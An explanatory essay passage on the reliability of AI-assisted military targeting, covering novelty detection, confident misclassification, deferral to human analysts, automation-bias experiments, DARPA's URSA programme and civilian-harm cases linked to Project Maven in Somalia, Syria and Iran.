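Developers can use a separate check to try to detect images unlike those in the training data. One method uses the network's features, the list of numbers it computes from an image before it calculates the scores. Developers store the features of the training images and measure how far each new image's features are from the nearest stored ones. They might set a distance limit that 95% of ordinary test images fall within, and have the machine abstain on anything farther away.

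Another method is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their scores. If five networks score a blurred streak at 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52% for "rifle", the close scores suggest that the evidence is balanced. If they score a crop sprayer at 10%, 30%, 60%, 80% and 95%, they have probably not learned anything reliable about sprayers. Comparing networks can therefore help to distinguish an unclear image from an unfamiliar object, which a single score cannot do.

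Neither method is reliable enough to use unsupervised. The distance check depends on features that the network learned for another purpose, and those features may not capture what is new about an image. The five networks share their training data, so they can all make the same mistake. Testers can check sprayers, drainpipes and any other objects that occur to them, but the objects they fail to anticipate are the most dangerous.

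The limit also involves a trade-off. If 5% of ordinary images fall outside it, 1,000 ordinary vehicles will produce about 50 needless warnings. After the first snowfall, nearly every image may look unfamiliar, and an operator might raise the limit just to keep working.

A targeting system should not treat an object as suspicious just because it is unfamiliar. Armed forces' archives probably cover civilian objects less completely than military ones, so many unfamiliar objects will be harmless. A warning that reads "no basis for a label" would be safer than one that reads "anomaly".

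### The confident error

The worst case for all these methods is an object outside the training data that gets a very high score, as can happen with the drainpipe on a pickup.

As a simplified example, a program sorts vehicles into two classes, "mounted gun" and "ordinary pickup". Its training images include tubes up to two metres long, and it has learned that longer tubes are more likely to be guns. For a two-metre tube, the raw score for "mounted gun" is 2 higher than for "ordinary pickup", and the gap grows by 2 for every extra metre. The softmax formula converts these gaps into confidence.

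| Object on the pickup | Gap between raw scores | Confidence in "mounted gun" | Decision under Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-metre gun | 2 | 88% | Ask |
| A five-metre drainpipe | 8 | 99.97% | Strike |

With the costs used earlier, the machine refers the real gun to a human and fires on the farmer. Its training data included no five-metre tubes, but its formula still counts the extra length as further evidence of a gun. Real networks are far more complicated, but their scores can also grow outside the range of their training images.

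These safeguards may all miss a drainpipe on a pickup that the classifier mistakes for a mounted gun. If the calibration images contained no drainpipes, the calibration would not correct for them, and the risk-coverage curve would look excellent. Conformal prediction would give the single label "mounted gun". A distance check would catch the drainpipe if the features recorded the tube's length, but not if they recorded only a tube on a pickup.

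The Air Force's missile recogniser was far less accurate on real data than its stated confidence implied. Defense One reports that Major General Simpson was more worried by this misplaced confidence than by the low accuracy. An inaccurate program that gives low confidence scores at least prompts its users to check for themselves.

People who know how developers trained a program can sometimes spot such errors when the program cannot. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a system's predictability depends partly on who is predicting it. For example, an engineer who knows that the archive contained no drainpipes has a reason to distrust the 99.97% figure, but an officer who sees only the figure does not.

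### Gathering more evidence

A fourth option, not among Chow's three, is to wait and collect more evidence. A drone can fly lower, look from the side or switch from a thermal camera to an ordinary one. This is worth the delay only if some possible result would change the decision. If p is 0.90, and another minute of the same view could only move it to between 0.85 and 0.95, the machine would still have to refer the case to a human, so it may as well do that now. A view from the side that could reveal the open end of a drainpipe is much more useful.

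More evidence will not help if the machine counts the same fact repeatedly, for example by treating each video frame of a drainpipe as new evidence that it is a gun.

A machine can also provoke a response. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, tried this in its Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) programme. According to DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, the programme aimed to identify hostile people in cities before American troops encountered them, while humans kept the final decision on how to respond.

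Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) describes an example from DARPA. A sensor detects someone walking towards a military base, away from the usual footpaths. A drone warns the person over a loudspeaker, and the person runs into a building. When the person comes out of another door and continues towards a restricted area, a second drone sets off a flash-bang device at a safe distance and gives a sterner warning. A third drone flies in front of the person and shines an eye-safe laser dot. The person keeps walking, so the system alerts a human supervisor and summarises the warnings and the person's responses.

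Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed URSA, compared this to a traffic checkpoint. In FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), he described soldiers with 15 seconds to decide whether a speeding van is full of explosives or children. A stop sign and a flare give the driver chances to react, and each reaction gives the soldiers more information.

How much a warning reveals about a person's intent depends on how differently hostile and innocent people react to it. In an invented example, 1% of the people approaching a patrol are hostile, and 60% of hostile people and 20% of innocent people fail to heed a warning. If each response is independent, someone who fails to heed three warnings has about a 21% chance of being hostile. But a deaf person will fail to heed every spoken warning, so the responses are not independent. If 5% of innocent people cannot hear or understand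 the warnings, and the overall rate for innocent people is still 20%, the chance after three unheeded warnings is only about 4%.

DARPA's laser dot therefore makes sense, because it can reach someone who did not hear the loudspeaker. Root himself raised the problem of deaf people, and noted that innocent people often react angrily. Someone having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone. He worried that the drones could end up "terrorizing the population". A frightened person may also run, as in DARPA's example, and a system that counts running as suspicious would then be treating a reaction to its own warning as evidence.

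Root said in the interview that once civilians had received every opportunity to leave, "anyone left would then have hostile intent", but shortly afterwards he said that someone who stayed outside might have a really good reason. His second statement is right. A system built on the first would treat a farmer who had to finish watering his field as a threat. Fighters could also obey the warning, and a drone that advises everyone to go indoors will not expose a sniper who is already there.

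Root told Defense One (*Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, 2019) that URSA was meant to operate by itself while suspicion was low and to involve a human more closely as suspicion rose. Paul Scharre, one of the programme's ethics advisers, was comfortable with automation that presented facts but less so with automation that made judgements. The summary in DARPA's example mostly keeps to facts. "Ignored three warnings" describes what happened, and a supervisor can still ask whether the person heard them, whereas "hostile intent: 80%" would already be a judgement about the person's intent.

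Root told FCW that there was little data on how people respond to such drones, and that he was "not convinced that it's going to work". FCW lists four companies with first-phase contracts worth $22.6 million in total. Kitware, a software company that worked on URSA, says that phase had three teams. Root had expected about two to advance to the second phase, but Kitware reports that only its own team, led by SoarTech, did so, with field tests planned until spring 2022.

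The programme got as far as a working demonstration. Colonel Jonathan Bennett of the 290th Military Police Brigade wrote that senior military police leaders watched one on 12 April 2023 and considered possible uses for their own missions. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) described URSA in the past tense, as an example of involving ethicists early, and gave no error rates. In July 2022, the Army Research Laboratory evaluated products from three companies for detecting and responding to unknown people near a chosen area. It concluded that they could handle "limited surveillance and reconnaissance tasks", which are much less demanding than working out who is hostile.

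Anyone who wanted to use URSA's method would need to know how often innocent people in the trials ignored every warning, and how often people playing attackers complied.

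## Handing the doubtful case to a human

When a machine withholds a label from a possible target, it can pass the decision on whether to strike to a human, which engineers call deferral. Deferral protects a civilian only if the human can judge the case better than the machine and has time to do so. The civilian's safety also depends on what the weapon does if nobody replies.

### What reaches the human

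Suppose a drone films the man with the unfamiliar crop sprayer working in a field, and its program scores him at 60% for "fighter". The program radios a request to an analyst at a distant base, with a still image, the last minute of video, the man's coordinates and the reason for the doubt.

The designer has to decide whether the request should also include the tentative label. A label such as "probably a fighter" may draw the analyst's attention to something real, but it may also lead the analyst to mistake a metal wand for a rifle barrel.

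An analyst who grew up on a farm may recognise the sprayer immediately. Others can do better than the machine if they can call nearby troops, ask someone from the district, check a no-strike list or replay earlier video of the same field. An analyst who has no special knowledge and sees only the same minute of video as the machine has little to add.

The human may have very little time to decide. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes an imaginary commander who has 90 seconds to approve or refuse a strike. An ally's program has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94. The evidence comes from 16 hours of work by allied analysts whom the commander has never met, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander improvises some questions and approves the strike. It goes as planned, which the article attributes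 to luck because the commander had no procedure to follow. In 90 seconds a commander cannot review 16 hours of evidence, and can only ask whether someone else did so properly. The program gave this target a high confidence score, and a doubtful case should need more time.

### When no answer comes

The analyst may be busy, or the radio link may fail, so the designer has to choose what the weapon does by default if no answer arrives before a deadline. It can hold fire or attack.

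The penalties used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule show how much this choice matters. The penalty was 100 for a false positive, 10 for a miss and 2 for asking a human. If a man is 50% likely to be a lawful target, holding fire without asking has an expected penalty of 5. Suppose that 30% of requests get no answer, and that the human is right whenever they answer.

| Default | Expected cost of asking |
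|---|---|
| Hold fire | 2 + 30% of 5 = 3.5 |
| Strike | 2 + 30% of 50 = 17 |

Asking a human is better than not asking if the system holds fire when it gets no answer. If it strikes instead, asking is more than three times as bad as simply holding fire, because every unanswered request leads to a strike on evidence that the machine had classed as too weak. A system that announces a strike and gives a human 20 seconds to veto it also strikes by default, even if its makers describe this as human control.

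For some defensive weapons, striking by default makes sense. A ship's gun that needs permission to fire may fire too late to stop a missile, and few civilian objects approach a warship the way a missile does. But in a counterinsurgency, most of the people in a drone's view are civilians, and a man with a sprayer rarely threatens anyone within the next minute.

Holding fire by default has a serious military disadvantage, because an enemy who jams the radio link can then block every strike that needs an answer. This gives armies a reason to let the weapon decide on its own. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, warn that continuous, high-bandwidth links are vulnerable to interference. They propose that a commander set the purpose and limits of a mission beforehand and let the machine make local decisions within them, which would also remove the delay of asking.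 Many Western armies already direct junior officers this way and call it mission command.

However, an order given before take-off cannot resolve the doubt about the man in the field, because it cannot establish that he is spraying crops. A junior officer without a radio can walk over and talk to him, but a drone that has lost its link has only its sensors and its training. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a subordinate is more likely to misinterpret a commander's intent in complex surroundings, and a village at war is highly complex.

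Orders given in advance could still determine what a weapon does by default when it cannot reach a human. Hepworth and colleagues describe Devitt's proposal for "advanced control directives", inspired by the instructions patients leave about their future medical care. These would list the actions a weapon may take in a range of situations. For example, a directive could allow a weapon that has lost its link to finish an attack a human has already approved, but forbid it to attack anyone new. Jamming would then prevent some of the army's strikes, but it would not give the weapon any more authority.

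Engineers can also make requests harder to jam by making them smaller. A still image and a one-word reply need far less capacity than live video, so they may get through when video does not. But a still image gives the analyst less evidence to judge from.

### Learning to defer

The simplest form of deferral looks only at the machine's own doubt, so it passes on cases that the machine finds hard even if people find them harder. Learning to defer is a method of training a system to pass on the cases that humans judge better. Developers collect images for which they know both the right answer and the answer a human gave. The system learns to predict where the human is likely to be wrong as well as where it is likely to be wrong itself. It then defers when

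machine's chance of error > human's chance of error + cost of asking,

with the cost of asking measured on the same scale as the errors. Developers can train the recogniser and the deferral rule together, so that the recogniser concentrates on the cases it will keep.

In the invented example below, asking a human has little downside, and the simpler system defers whenever its own chance of error is above 20%.

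| Case | Machine wrong | Human wrong | Simple deferral | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pickup in daylight | 2% | 4% | Machine keeps it | Machine keeps it |
| Farm trailer under a tarpaulin | 15% | 3% | Machine keeps it | Human decides |
| Man with a crop sprayer | 30% | 5% | Human decides | Human decides |
| Thin streak on night video | 40% | 45% | Human decides | Machine keeps it |

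The trailer shows the advantage of learning to defer, because a human judges it much better than the machine, even though the machine's confidence is fairly high. The machine keeps the streak, where it will be wrong 40% of the time, because a human would be wrong even more often. A targeting system therefore also needs the option of holding fire when neither can judge the case.

The method needs many cases in which somebody knows the truth, and these are scarce in a counterinsurgency. What the system learns also applies only to the conditions in which the developers collected the analysts' answers. Analysts who were right 95% of the time with two minutes for each image may do much worse with 20 seconds. The system also cannot learn that humans are better than it is at recognising drainpipes if the training images contain no drainpipes.

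### Adding up the errors

A developer who wants to know whether deferral helps has to count the errors of the machine and the human together:

total error = (share kept × machine's error rate on kept cases) + (share deferred × human error rate on deferred cases)

Program A, the invented example from the discussion of selective classification, made 150 errors in 1,000 images, 60 of them in the 800 images it was most confident about. Suppose it classifies those 800 itself and defers the other 200, where it made the remaining 90 errors, to a human.

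| Human error rate on the deferred 200 | Machine's errors | Human's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 25% | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| 40% | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| 50% | 60 | 100 | 160 |

Deferral nearly halves the errors if the human is wrong about only 10% of the deferred images. If the human is wrong about 40%, deferral prevents only 10 of 150 errors. Above 45%, it causes more errors than it prevents.

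An analyst's average error rate is not enough to tell which row applies. Suppose an analyst would make 100 errors if she judged all 1,000 images, a rate of 10%. If darkness and distance cause most errors for both her and the machine, 80 of her 100 errors might fall among the 200 images the machine defers. With the machine's 60 errors on the other 800 images, the total is 140, which is 40 more than she would have made alone. To measure the benefit of deferring, testers have to give people the cases that the machine actually defers.

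Deferral also does not correct confident mistakes. Program B, which also made 150 errors, made 90 of them in the 800 images it was most confident about. Even if a human judged all the remaining images correctly, those 90 errors would remain.

The human's error rate also depends on how many requests arrive. If program A processes 1,000 images an hour and defers 200, a single analyst has 18 seconds for each, about as long as one Israeli officer said he spent on each of Lavender's junior targets. If it defers 500, the analyst has about 7 seconds. Program A then makes only 10 errors in the 500 images it keeps, so the total would fall to 60 if the analyst were still wrong 10% of the time. But if haste raises the analyst's error rate to 30%, the total is 160, more than the machine would make alone.

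These averages also depend on requests arriving evenly. A drone over a market might send 10 at once. If each takes two minutes to check, the last one waits 18 minutes, so the system may apply its default before anyone looks at that case, even though the radio works.

### Automation bias

The calculation so far has treated the human's judgement as independent of the machine's, but automation bias can make people repeat the machine's errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) contrasts this bias with algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm, especially when the stakes are high. Automation bias can do harm when the machine is wrong, and algorithm aversion can do harm when it is right.

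Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, distinguish two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, a person follows the machine despite contrary information. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Deferral may encourage omission errors, since an analyst who is asked about doubtful cases may assume all the others are fine. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also describe a "moral buffer", meaning that people may prefer to follow a machine because they will feel less guilty if things go wrong.

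Automation bias also occurs outside the laboratory. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, killed three people. Its automated system for tracking aircraft and telling friend from enemy failed, and the established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

### Random advice about simulated strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people follow an unreliable machine when deciding whether to kill. Each participant completed 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. In each round, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

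After the participant answered, a robot gave its own opinion. It agreed in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had said at the start that it could make mistakes. Participants had seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike can do. They never learned whether their answers were right.

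| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed with them. Following the robot when it disagreed was a bad strategy, because a robot that contradicts someone who is right 65% of the time is right only 35% of the time.

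The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. The less confident people had been in their first answer, the more likely they were to change it. They were also more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than "ally" to "enemy", so the robot led them to spare enemies more readily than to kill allies.

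Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting. It tests memory for a symbol, and the participants were not soldiers. An analyst who can replay a video is more likely to resist bad advice than someone trying to remember an image shown for less than a second.

### Advice about friendly and enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged whether each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had been extensively tested and trained or was still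 being tested and trained.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This is far below the rates in the simulated drone strikes, at least partly because it includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's answer. If the advice was right and wrong equally often, it contradicted participants in about half the rounds, so they changed their answers in up to about 46% of the disagreements. Doing so was not always an error, since some of the advice was right.

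People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers rely on a program more, although the survey compared different people and did not train anyone. Describing the source as thoroughly tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, so warning users that a program is still in testing may do little to reduce their reliance on it.

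### Cadets and mock labels

The Australian Army study by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used a military sample and found no such influence. In 2024, cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting troops 500 metres away. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a person produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and they clicked a mouse to shoot. Some clips carried labels, which could be right or wrong, imitating those of a tool such as Athena AI. The researchers showed clear clips to 54 cadets, then darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27.

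The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. With clear clips, cadets made the right decision 78.6% of the time with a correct label, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with a wrong one. With blurred clips, they did best when the label was wrong, at 72.2%. The report lists these figures under one of its two sets of clips, but their averages match its overall results for both sets.

With only 27 people, the study could have missed a real effect. For one set of blurred clips, the researchers' model estimated an 87% chance of a correct decision with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even this gap was not statistically significant. Cadets also reported relying on labels more when the picture was poor. In about 38% of their responses to correct labels on blurred clips, they said the label had helped, compared with 29% on clear clips.

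The most worrying result involves an oddly shaped camera. In the model, when a person wore military clothing and the label on the screen was wrong, cadets correctly shot 94% of the time if the person held a rifle. If the person held the camera instead, cadets correctly held fire only 32% of the time with clear clips and 20% with blurred ones. A recogniser might defer to a human when it meets an unfamiliar object, but in these conditions most of the cadets would have shot an unarmed person.

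The report nevertheless concludes that cadets hesitated to shoot. It puts their accuracy with clear clips at 96.1% when they should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have shot. With roughly equal numbers of armed and unarmed people, those rates would average about 82%, but the report gives an overall rate of 77.6%. The figures are consistent if 68.9% is instead the share of shots that were correct. Then about 31% of the shots with clear clips, and 37% with blurred ones, hit someone holding a camera or phone.

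### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people different chances to check the advice. The cadets could watch the object, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing a mistake. About half the labels were wrong, so ignoring them was sensible. The people in the simulated drone strikes had only a fading memory of the image and never learned that the robot's opinions were random. The aircraft survey fell between these two, with obscured pictures, little time and feedback only during practice.

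Other experiments found that people follow a machine when their own evidence is poor. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes one in which participants tried to pick out a terrorist from scanning results. Without advice, nobody chose person C. When participants learned that an AI had named C, 35% chose C too. They said they trusted AI and believed it did not make mistakes.

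People seem more sceptical when the question is openly moral. *Robots in the moral loop* reports a field study of military decisions in which participants received ethical advice from a robot or a human. No one advised by the robot reported following it blindly, and one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These are self-reports, so they may understate the robot's influence. A targeting program also rarely presents its output as a moral opinion. A label such as "man with rifle" looks like a fact, even though a decision to kill may depend on it.

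Deferred cases are more like the simulated drone strikes than the cadets' clear clips. A machine defers them because the evidence is weak, and analysts seldom find out whether they were right. Analysts are therefore likely to be most open to the machine's influence in the cases where its suggestions are least reliable. But a machine can defer without suggesting a label, for example by sending only "no basis for a label", so that the analyst has none to copy.

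### Making the human's judgement count

Some designers want the analyst to record a judgement before seeing the machine's. Participants in Holbrook's study did this, and most still changed their judgement when the robot gave a different one. The first judgement is more useful if it restricts what happens next. An army could forbid a strike on anyone the analyst first judged to be a civilian unless new evidence arrives, without counting the machine's judgement as new evidence. Some first judgements would be wrong, so some fighters would escape.

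Holbrook and colleagues also suggest making people think for a while before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI. The participants were planning healthy meals, so the method still needs testing with targeting analysts who are short of time.

A request could also present evidence against a strike, such as the frames in which the object looks least like a weapon, or a report of children nearby. In Uruzgan, the imagery analysts' reports of children could reach the ground team only through the Predator crew, which played them down. A screen showing the analysts' own reports would have let the commander read them directly. But a request can include only evidence that a person or program has noticed, and if it shows none, an officer may wrongly conclude that none exists.

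The wording of a request may also affect how far people trust the agent making it. *Teammates Instead of Tools* reports a target-identification experiment in which people distrusted a software agent most when it advised them what it "thinks" a target is, and less when it said it had "marked" the target and asked for consent. The researchers suggest that "thinks" may prompt people to ask why the agent thinks so, though they did not test the wording separately. If they are right, the more tentative wording would suit a doubtful case, because the analyst ought to ask that question.

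The Cove proposes a spoken routine in which the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each. The source of the data could give the commander a reason to doubt the score, but reading out "0.94" does not make it accurate. The article also proposes five questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. This question is the most useful because it prevents the commander from treating the AI's label as confirmation of itself. However, the article's scenario allows only 30 seconds, which would give the officer six seconds per question.

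The Cove recommends a second reviewer for strikes above a chosen level of risk. This is most useful when the two reviewers work separately. Suppose each wrongly approves strikes on 20% of the civilians in deferred cases, and a strike needs both approvals. If their errors are independent, they together approve strikes on only 4% of those civilians. If they look at the same blurred video, or the second has already heard the first one's answer, the figure may stay close to 20%. Giving the second reviewer a different source, such as a call to troops on the ground, and hiding the first reviewer's answer would therefore help. Requiring two approvals also means missing more fighters. If each reviewer correctly approves strikes on 80% of fighters, two independent reviewers together approve only 64%.

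All of these remedies take time, so they work only if each analyst's workload is limited. An army could work out how many cases an analyst can check properly in an hour and have the system hold fire on the rest. At two minutes a case, an analyst can check 30 an hour, so 200 requests an hour would need seven analysts even if the requests arrived evenly. Without such a limit, commanders could add drones without adding analysts, and each request would get less attention.

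An army can also reduce the number of requests by settling some questions before the drone takes off, as the international force in Afghanistan did by studying normal local activity. CNA recommended human control throughout the targeting process. It criticised the belief, widespread in the first four years of international talks on autonomous weapons, that human control over the final decision to fire would be enough to protect civilians.

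## What field use of AI-assisted targeting has shown

American forces have used Project Maven in real operations since December 2017. Maven is decision-support software, so its use is evidence of what happens when people and software choose targets together, but only weak evidence of how autonomous weapons would behave. The evidence is hard to interpret because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

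### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Katrina Manson's reporting, Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle, an airbase that US special forces used. By then the United States had spent more than a decade fighting al-Shabaab, an insurgent group, with raids and drone strikes. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at what happened to civilians before and after that date, using the records of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version in The Intercept, relays these figures:

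| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from more frequent strikes. The minimum toll rose from 0.39 deaths per strike before Maven to 0.52 after. At the earlier rate, the 153 strikes after Maven would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more frequent strikes and about 19 reflect a higher toll per strike.

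The higher toll per strike could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk to civilians had stayed the same and each strike were independent, a gap at least this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars builds its records from official statements, news reports, photographs, videos, social media and internal military documents that journalists have obtained. It then grades each allegation. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in cases where Airwars considers the reporting fair or US forces have confirmed the harm. Including weaker allegations raises the range to 244 to 407. US forces admit five deaths. The minimum figures in the Maven comparison add up to 104 deaths in four years, which is more than the minimum of 91 for the whole campaign.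 The comparison must therefore include some of the weaker allegations, unless Airwars has since upgraded many cases.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. According to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026), the new rules also moved approval of strikes from the White House to lower levels of command. The Intercept also mentions greater use of private contractors. The looser rules could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one without any new software. The figures from before Maven already include some strikes under these rules.

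It is also unclear how much anyone relied on Maven. Analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first version because its labels flickered, so Maven may have had little influence during part of the "after" period. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the analysis, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading, but the figures do not show that Maven increased harm either. If the looser rules alone would have doubled the deaths per strike, a rise of only a third would mean that something had saved lives, possibly Maven. The Intercept admits, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, that establishing AI's role in a large enough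 sample is "nigh impossible".

At least one strike in the "after" period involved misidentification. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records that a US air strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018 killed up to four civilians, including a woman and a child, and reportedly up to five al-Shabaab fighters. US Africa Command denied for a year that civilians had died, then admitted it. An investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center (2023) into what appears to be the same strike found that the Americans had mistaken a woman and child for an adult man, and never knew how many people they had killed.

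No one has publicly linked this strike to Maven, but it is a useful test of the three measures. Emblem recognition would not have protected people who carried no marking. A program could have reported that it could not tell how many people were present or whether one was a child. But such a warning stops a strike only if the rules require waiting at that level of doubt, and the administration had just loosened the rules. Referring doubtful cases to a human has the same weakness, because humans were already approving the strikes.

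Repeating the comparison for recent years would be even harder because Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing Campaign*, counts 106 strikes that the command had acknowledged in 2026 by early December.

### Barisha, October 2019

The best-documented strike in which Maven reportedly played a part took place in Syria. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle driving south through the village that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle.

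Barakat, a 35-year-old man in the vehicle, told the American public broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had finished work at an olive press and that they were driving him home. The attack blew off his right arm, partly disabled his left hand, and killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

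Maven's role became public only in 2026. The claim that it found the vehicle rests on Manson's book, and the claim that the men were farm workers rests on Barakat's account. Shabibi calls the attack "AI-powered" but does not say what label Maven gave the vehicle. If the label was "vehicle", the software was right. If Barakat's account is true, the false positive was the ground commander's judgement that the men were a threat.

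Correct detections can still lead to wrongful deaths, because they draw troops' attention to more civilian vehicles, some of which the troops may mistake for threats. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles pass close to a series of raids, and the troops wrongly attack 5% of those they notice. If they notice 20, they hit one. If software helps them notice 80 and their judgement stays the same, they hit four, even though the software has made no mistakes. The same software would also help them notice more real attackers, which is why troops would want it.

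The three men had no protective emblem for a machine to recognise. Flagging doubt about the object would not have helped either, because it really was a vehicle. A warning that read "vehicle, occupants unknown" would have been more useful, but it would have had to be as prominent on the screen as the detection. A human, the commander, had already made the decision in the middle of a raid, about 300 metres from its target. Another person could have improved on that decision only by finding out something new, for instance by watching whether the vehicle drove past.

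### Finding out whether AI was involved

Even when the US military admits that it killed a civilian, outsiders may not learn what part software played. A US air strike on 2 February 2024 killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, as saying that her command had been using computer vision to find possible threats and had recently had "more opportunities to target". In late 2024 the military accepted that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, and the following July it confirmed one man's death.

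Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson replied that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". This may be true, since a command can use computer vision in some strikes and not in others. But investigators could find "no indication" either because a complete log showed no AI use or because there was no log to check.

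In The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes. A log would need to record what the software detected and when, what labels it showed and whether anyone opened them. Without such a log, no one can count how often software caused or prevented an error.

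### Minab, 28 February 2026

In Iran, by contrast, the United States and Israel were attacking a state with fixed bases, and planners had chosen the targets before the fighting began. On the first day, US missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials.

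NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises the fullest account, which is by Bloomberg. Bloomberg's account relies largely on more than two dozen anonymous current and former US officials. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The US did not update its record as the buildings changed over the years.

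| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2017 | Builders put up walls and separate entrances between school and base | The main targeting database classifies the site as an IRGC facility |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | No change |
| 2019 | The site is a school | Some analysts note the changes, but in a system with no connection to the main database |
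| February 2026 | The school operates openly | The main database still lists an IRGC facility, and the site becomes a target |

The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. That account is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, unless the officials' images were older or less clear than reported, or no one recognised what was in them.

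The officials said the planners also had less time to finalise the targets because the administration urgently ordered the assault in the last days of February. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially in a war that the attacker chose to start.

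Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and, officials said, cut hours of work to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contract promises.

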